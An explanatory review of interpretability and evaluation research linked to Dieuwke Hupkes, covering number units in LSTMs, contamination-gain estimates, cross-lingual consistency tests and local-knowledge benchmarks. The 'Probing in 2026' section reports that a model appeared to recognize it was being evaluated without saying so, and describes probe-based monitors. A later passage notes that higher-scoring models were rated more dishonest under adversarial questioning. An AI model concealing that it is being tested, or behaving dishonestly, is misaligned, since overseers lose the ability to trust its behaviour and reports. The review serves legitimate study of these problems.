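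In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, again including Hupkes, studied the same language model one unit at a time. They set each unit's activation to zero in turn and tested the model on constructed sentences, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Accuracy on the hardest sentences consistently fell to about chance only when they zeroed unit 776 or unit 988.

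| Example | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | small or no drop |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | small or no drop | 54.2% |
| the boy greets | 100% | small or no drop | small or no drop |

Unit 776 carries plural number over long distances, and unit 988 carries singular number. Using a linear probe for a word's depth in the sentence's structure, the group found a third unit, 1150, which stays active from the subject to the verb. Its connections make the two number units keep their information until the verb arrives. A probe can therefore suggest which units to examine, and disabling those units tests whether they matter.

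The model still handles short sentences without the two number units because other units also store number. But those other units store the number of the most recent noun, so they mislead the model when "cars" comes between "boy" and "greets". Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two long-range units almost always held the correct number even when the model chose the wrong verb. A model can contain the right information, normally use it, and still give a wrong answer because something else interferes. This interference may partly explain why Giulianelli and colleagues could read the number less well in sentences the model got wrong. Their classifiers used whole layers, so they probably picked up the misleading units too.

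Each of the two units matters only for its own grammatical number, and losing unit 988, the singular unit, did little harm when the noun in between was also singular. Proff's profile, written for a general audience, simplifies this to say that the network could no longer process long-distance dependencies when the researchers disabled one of the units. The profile adds that in a follow-up, apparently *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), people and networks made similar errors when one long-distance dependency was inside another. This bears on Hupkes's original question about human language, but similar errors don't by themselves show that people and networks use the same mechanism.

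### From one mechanism to a general ability

The number units show how one model handles one rule of English, but not that it has a general command of grammar. Even with both units intact, the model chose the wrong verb form in about 13% of sentences like "the boy near the cars greets". Testing a more general claim would involve checking whether a model treats related constructions as cases of the same rule.

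*Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (2024), by Weber, Bruni and colleagues, with Hupkes as one of two senior authors, examines how a model links different constructions, rather than inferring its processing from benchmark scores. "Anything" is acceptable in "John did not see anything" and in "If John sees anything, he will be surprised", but not in "John did see anything". A model could learn separately that "anything" goes with "not" and with "if", or it could learn what the two contexts have in common. Either way, it would judge these sentences correctly. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021) had already used the way a model learns such contexts as evidence about whether it connects them.

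Weber and colleagues studied 67 constructions from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a small difference makes one sentence ungrammatical. They briefly trained a separate copy of the model on each construction and measured how its accuracy on all the others changed. If training on one construction improves accuracy on another, the model presumably handles the two in a related way. The map of these relations is the *task space*.

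Every English sentence involves several rules, so ordinary training would have affected many of them. The group therefore computed the update to the model's parameters for the grammatical sentences, subtracted the update for the ungrammatical ones, and applied the difference only where it was large enough. On average, this changed about 5% of the parameters. The method improved the model's handling of the target construction at least as much as ordinary training did, and disturbed its general language ability much less.

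They compared models with 27, 70 and 203 million parameters, and found that larger models generalized more on the whole, but not for every kind of construction. Effects were scored from −1, the largest possible loss, to 1, the largest possible improvement. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books"), the average effect among constructions rose from 0.24 in the smallest model to 0.56 in the largest. For binding, the rules for words such as "himself", it was 0.03 at every size, which suggests a separate solution for each construction. For irregular word forms it fell from −0.42 to −0.97, so in the largest model learning one use almost wiped out another.

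In the largest model, the effects correlated only modestly with the grammatical grouping (0.33), but even less with vocabulary overlap (0.16), so shared vocabulary does not seem to explain the pattern.

A more serious weakness is that the training and test sentences came from the same templates. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be entirely sure whether they taught the model a construction or a quirk of the templates, and say that test sentences from a separate distribution would settle the question. Hupkes's argument about i.i.d. tests therefore also applies to this method for looking inside the model. The method also depends on minimal pairs, which are uncommon outside linguistics, and on categories that people defined in advance.

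### Probing in 2026

These experiments used models far smaller than current ones, and full explanations have been hard to obtain at larger scale. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

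Interest in reading internal states has nevertheless grown. Lindsey explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more. Probes also take little extra compute, since the model computes its internal states anyway. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published designs that month for misuse-detection probes practical enough for production. Like diagnostic classifiers, these probes are small classifiers trained on hidden states, but their purpose is different. A misuse detector can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information the detector picks up, as long as the detector also works on attacks unlike those in its training data.

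A diagnostic classifier can only test a hypothesis that researchers already have. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this limitation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases where the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated but did not say so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true descriptions, they checked such findings with other methods.

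Reading information from a network's internal states therefore does not by itself show that the model uses it. The review *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* lists as one problem with probes that they detect correlations rather than causal variables. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

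## What benchmarks can show when the training data are unknown

Tools for examining a model's internal states cannot yet establish what it can do, so developers and users still depend on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Treating a benchmark score as evidence of generalization requires knowing how the items differ from the model's training data. Hupkes says in the abstract of her April 2023 talk in Bristol that the field now uses "gigantic uncontrolled training corpora" that may already contain large parts of the test data.

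With PCFG SET, Hupkes's group could delete every item containing `swap repeat` from the training data and be certain that the network had never been trained on that pair. Researchers can't do this for a model that a company has pretrained in several stages on trillions of words, many of them undisclosed, so any shift between training and test data is an assumption they can't check. In slides for a 2026 workshop in Warsaw, Hupkes concluded that traditional compositionality tests are close to impossible for such models, and asked whether the field still needs them. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) likewise calls SCAN, COGS and PCFG SET a poor fit for pretrained models, because they rely on controlled splits meant for models trained from scratch.

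The 2022 preprint on the taxonomy had already raised the possibility that models don't need complex forms of generalization when most uses resemble the training data. Even then, users would want to know whether a model scored well because it has the ability being tested or because it memorized the answers. Hupkes has worked on measuring how much models' scores rise when they have seen the test items. She has also worked on tests that compare a model's answers with each other, which can be used without knowing the training data.

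### How much contamination raises a score

A benchmark is contaminated when the training data contain its test items or close copies of them. This can happen by accident, as when parts of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, ended up in GPT-4's training data. Contamination is also hard to define precisely. For example, it isn't obvious whether a maths problem should count as contaminated if it shares half a sentence with one web page among billions.

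Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, propose to settle such cases by their effect. Hupkes is the last author. On their approach, called ConTAM, a definition of contamination is useful if models do better on the items it flags. A contamination metric gives each test item a score from 0 to 1 for its overlap with the training data, and flags the items above some threshold. The *estimated performance gain* is then

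gain = score on all items − score on unflagged items.

If a metric flags a share f of the items, this is the same as

gain = f × (score on flagged items − score on unflagged items).

Suppose a metric flags 400 of 1,000 items, and a model is right on 80% of those and 50% of the rest. Its overall score is 62%, so the estimated gain over its 50% on the unflagged items is 12 points. If the metric flagged only two items, the gain could not exceed 0.1 points.

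To choose a threshold, Singh and colleagues divide the gain by its standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the whole benchmark and N is the number of unflagged items. In the example, this gives 0.12 / (0.485/√600) ≈ 6.1. For each model and benchmark, they choose the threshold with the highest ratio.

They applied this to 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training data they could search, namely four sizes of Meta's early Llama 1 model and three sizes of the open Pythia model. Three of their four metrics came from earlier work and add up all the matching passages in an item, so an item can score high just because it contains several stock phrases from unrelated pages. Their new metric counts only the longest match. It showed significant gains on ten benchmarks and was the only metric to show any on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH and the programming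 benchmark MBPP.

The estimated gains for the biggest Llama 1 model were about 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval, another programming test. They were at least 10 points on three more benchmarks. Pythia's estimated gains were mostly between 2 and 8 points.

Developers had often reported a lot of contamination but little or no effect on scores. Singh and colleagues think the developers' metrics caused this result, partly by ignoring short overlaps. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, about 68% of items shared a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with the Llama 1 training data, but only 34% shared a run of ten. The items that the ten-token rule missed also contributed to the gain in scores. Even a single occurrence in the training data seemed to affect scores.

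These gains are correlations, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Flagged items could be easier for another reason, such as covering common topics. Choosing the threshold that gives the strongest result also pushes the estimates up. A cleaner experiment would train the same model with and without the test items. Singh and colleagues cite one such experiment, which found modest improvements, but its models had only 124 million parameters. In about half of Singh and colleagues' own comparisons, larger models gained more from contamination. The 25 points are therefore good evidence that contamination can matter a lot, but a developer shouldn't simply subtract them from the score.

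The method also misses paraphrased test items, and it can't give an estimate when a metric flags nearly every item. The main obstacle for users is that it requires searching the training data, which developers can do for their own models but outsiders usually can't.

Even without contamination, a small difference between two scores may be due to chance. Hupkes co-wrote a study of variance in benchmark scores, and the developers of Llama 3, whose pretraining evaluations she led, reported 95% confidence intervals. For a score of 62% on 1,000 items, the interval is about 3 points either way, so a two-point lead over another model would be weak evidence that the model is better.

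### Asking the same question in another form

If you ask a bilingual colleague whether a statement is true, you expect the same answer in French and English. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Separating form and meaning*, turn this expectation into a test. They borrow loosely from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who pointed out that "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same object, Venus, in different ways. Someone who knows this should give the same answers about Venus under either name.

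One of their tasks is to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Take the claims that the Tabaci is a tributary of the Leurda and that the Leurda is a tributary of the Tabaci. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers the question in English.
2. The same model translates the instruction and the sentences into German.
3. It answers the German version as a new question.
4. The researchers compare the two answers.

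The correct answer is "no". If the model answers "yes" and then "ja", it is wrong twice but consistent. If it answers "yes" and then "nein", it is inconsistent, although the second answer is right. The consistency score is the share of items on which the two answers agree. Because the model translates the sentences itself, a disagreement can't come from a translator reading them differently.

Ohmer and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on this task (PAWS-X) and on natural language inference (XNLI). The last column below follows from the accuracies, since two sets of answers with different accuracies can't be identical.

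| Task and translation | Accuracy in English | Accuracy on its own translation | Consistency | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X, into German | 77% | 76% | 84% | 99% |
| PAWS-X, into Chinese | 77% | 66% | 76% | 89% |
| XNLI, into German | 71% | 60% | 74% | 89% |
| XNLI, into Chinese | 71% | 60% | 67% | 89% |

In the first row, the model changed its answer between languages on 16% of the items even though the two accuracies are almost equal, so comparing only the accuracies would miss the effect of language. If its successes in the two languages had been unrelated, the answers would have agreed on about 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.24 = 64% of items, rather than the observed 84%. The model therefore carried over a good deal between the languages, but far from everything.

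When the researchers asked the same English question twice, the answers agreed 98% to 99% of the time, so random variation explains little of the inconsistency. But they ran the model at a temperature of 0.25, which exaggerates differences in probability between answers. If one answer is 3 times as likely as another, this setting makes it 81 times as likely, so even a weak preference produces consistent answers. Some answers may therefore have changed because translation slightly shifted probabilities that were already close. The user still gets a different answer, but this is a milder fault than having separate beliefs in German and English.

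Poor translation is the most obvious alternative explanation. The translations scored well on standard measures of quality, except those from Chinese into English, and the quality of an individual translation was almost unrelated to consistency (correlations of at most 0.09). In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) ran a stronger check on a later version of GPT-3.5 by replacing the model's translations of the test items with the benchmarks' reference translations. If bad translation were the cause, consistency should have risen, but it fell in six of seven cases, by up to 5.2 points, and rose by 0.7 in the other.

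The 2024 paper also covers simple factual questions reworded within English. When asked who won the bronze medal in the women's downhill at the 1988 Winter Olympics, the model named Brigitte Oertli. When it answered its own paraphrase of the question, it named Karin Dedler. Across the downhill questions, its answers to the original and the paraphrase agreed 61.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% when the same wording was asked twice.

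Ohmer and colleagues consider consistent wrong answers more informative than consistent right ones. A model could learn the same fact separately from German and English text without connecting the two, but it is less likely to pick up the same mistake twice. In the first row of the table, the model repeated its answer in German on 89% of the items it had got right in English and 67% of those it had got wrong. So it probably learned some of its correct answers separately in each language.

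Here the method depends least on knowing the training data, but contamination can still affect it. The translations are new each time, so they can't have leaked in advance, but the English originals may be in the training data. A model that has memorized an English answer but fails on the German version would get a lower consistency score, and the reason wouldn't be clear from the score alone.

A high score would not show that a model's answers are good, either. The 2023 paper claims that consistency measures robustness, and that a consistent model can still give biased or offensive answers. In July 2025 Hupkes gave an interview that, according to Women in AI Research's *All Episodes*, covered what consistency "tells us about AI alignment".

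### Local questions in 31 languages

Most benchmarks in languages other than English are translations from English. For example, they test whether a model can answer in Swedish, but seldom whether it knows things that mainly Swedish speakers ask about. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers write 500 questions for each of 31 languages, based on popular Wikipedia pages about local topics. A singer unknown outside Sweden would count as a local topic, but YouTube would not. Translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions written in those languages into English.

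Hupkes and Bogoychev made half of the questions public and kept the other half private to prevent contamination. They drew the private half from less visited pages so that it would also test rarer knowledge. Average scores were 24 on the public half and 21 on the private half. The results below are for the public half.

None of the 11 models did well. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average, 34.4% correct, closely followed by Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. All three had gaps of 35 to 49 points between their best and worst languages.

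For some languages, the best models' scores on local questions differed by more than 20 points from their scores on questions translated from English. The two sets contain different questions, so this gap does not measure inconsistency, but it does show that a developer using a translated benchmark could choose the wrong languages to improve. That conclusion needs some care, since local questions may be harder in one language than in another. Tagalog came second among the languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were easier. The models ranked the same on local and translated questions, so a translated benchmark may be good enough for choosing between models.

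Testing whether knowledge carries over between languages requires comparing answers to the same question in each language. The three best models scored 3 to 6 points higher on local questions in the original language than in English, although they generally do better in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev also took the questions a model answered correctly in at least one language and calculated the share it answered correctly in both. The highest share was 46%. For example, if a model answered 30 of 100 questions correctly in each language, and 19 of those were the same, it would have answered 41 correctly in at least one language, and 19/41 is 46%.

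Unlike the measure in the GPT-3.5 studies, this one leaves out wrong answers, because it was impractical to check whether two wrong answers in different languages matched. It also can't show which model transfers knowledge best. A model with a small gap may just have been trained on more of the local facts in English, and only someone with access to its training data could find out.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

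GPT-3.5 and the models tested on MultiLoKo are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of reliability, by Google researchers not connected with Hupkes. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question several times.

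The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%. Random errors would account for part of that drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. But for someone who wants to automate a task, the consistency score is often the relevant one.

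The 86% probably understates how reliable these models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the groups from questions that at least one of five models had already failed at least once. The figure is also weaker evidence about text, which Hupkes's tests use, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. And the benchmark gives credit only for correct answers, whereas Ohmer and colleagues also give credit for repeating a mistake. The benchmark shows that a gap between single-try accuracy and reliability persists in the best models of late 2026, but not whether they still change their answers when the same question is asked in another language.

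### Failing a test without lacking the ability

When allowed several tries, the five best models solved every group of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. They seem to have had the required abilities and sometimes failed to use them. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) warn against overlooking this possibility, because something incidental to the ability, such as an awkward answer format, can make a competent model fail. They also object to dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent merely because people would use a different one.

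Hupkes's own studies contain good examples of the first problem. One is in MultiLoKo, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% on average across the languages but only 4.8% on the English questions. The English score was low because the automatic scoring could not process the form of Claude's answers, so Hupkes and Bogoychev left Claude out of their comparisons between languages. Had they included it, Claude would have appeared to know far more about local topics when asked in the local language than when asked in English.

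GPT-3.5 scored 48% on the German version of XNLI, but 65% when it first translated the German instruction and sentences into English. The first score evidently understated the model's ability, and the German instruction seems to have been the main obstacle.

Ohmer and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by translating the instruction and the sentences separately. On the PAWS-X task, consistency was 93% when only the instruction was in German and 85% when only the sentences were. Misunderstood instructions therefore can't account for all of the inconsistency. But inconsistent answers still don't establish that the model lacks a language-independent understanding, because it might have one and fail to use it when the input is in German.

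If a shop answers customers in German without adding the translation step, a score like the 48% on XNLI is the relevant one, regardless of what the model could do in English. That score is misleading for a scientist who wants to know what the model has learned. Millière and Rathkopf recommend combining behavioural tests with studies of a model's mechanisms. Researchers could study those mechanisms with probes and the kind of intervention that Giulianelli and colleagues made.

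The objection about the second problem is harder to answer. Ohmer and colleagues compare GPT-3.5 with a bilingual person and count separate learning in each language as a shortcoming, but users would never notice it if a model learned every fact correctly in every language. In practice, a model's knowledge differs between languages, as the 46% overlap in MultiLoKo suggests, so the shortcoming identified by the human comparison is one that users would care about too.

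### Benchmarks and human ratings

Ordinary benchmarks also have real evidence in their favour. Hupkes co-wrote a study that compared 160 benchmarks with people's ratings of models' answers, and most of the benchmarks predicted the ratings well. A company that wants to know which of its models people will prefer can therefore learn a lot from benchmark scores, even if some of the test items were in the training data.

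But models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings on safety and on dishonesty under adversarial questioning. General benchmarks would have misled a developer who used them as a substitute for safety testing. A good rating also doesn't rule out the inconsistencies that Ohmer and colleagues found, because a person who rates one answer in English doesn't see what the model would have answered in German.
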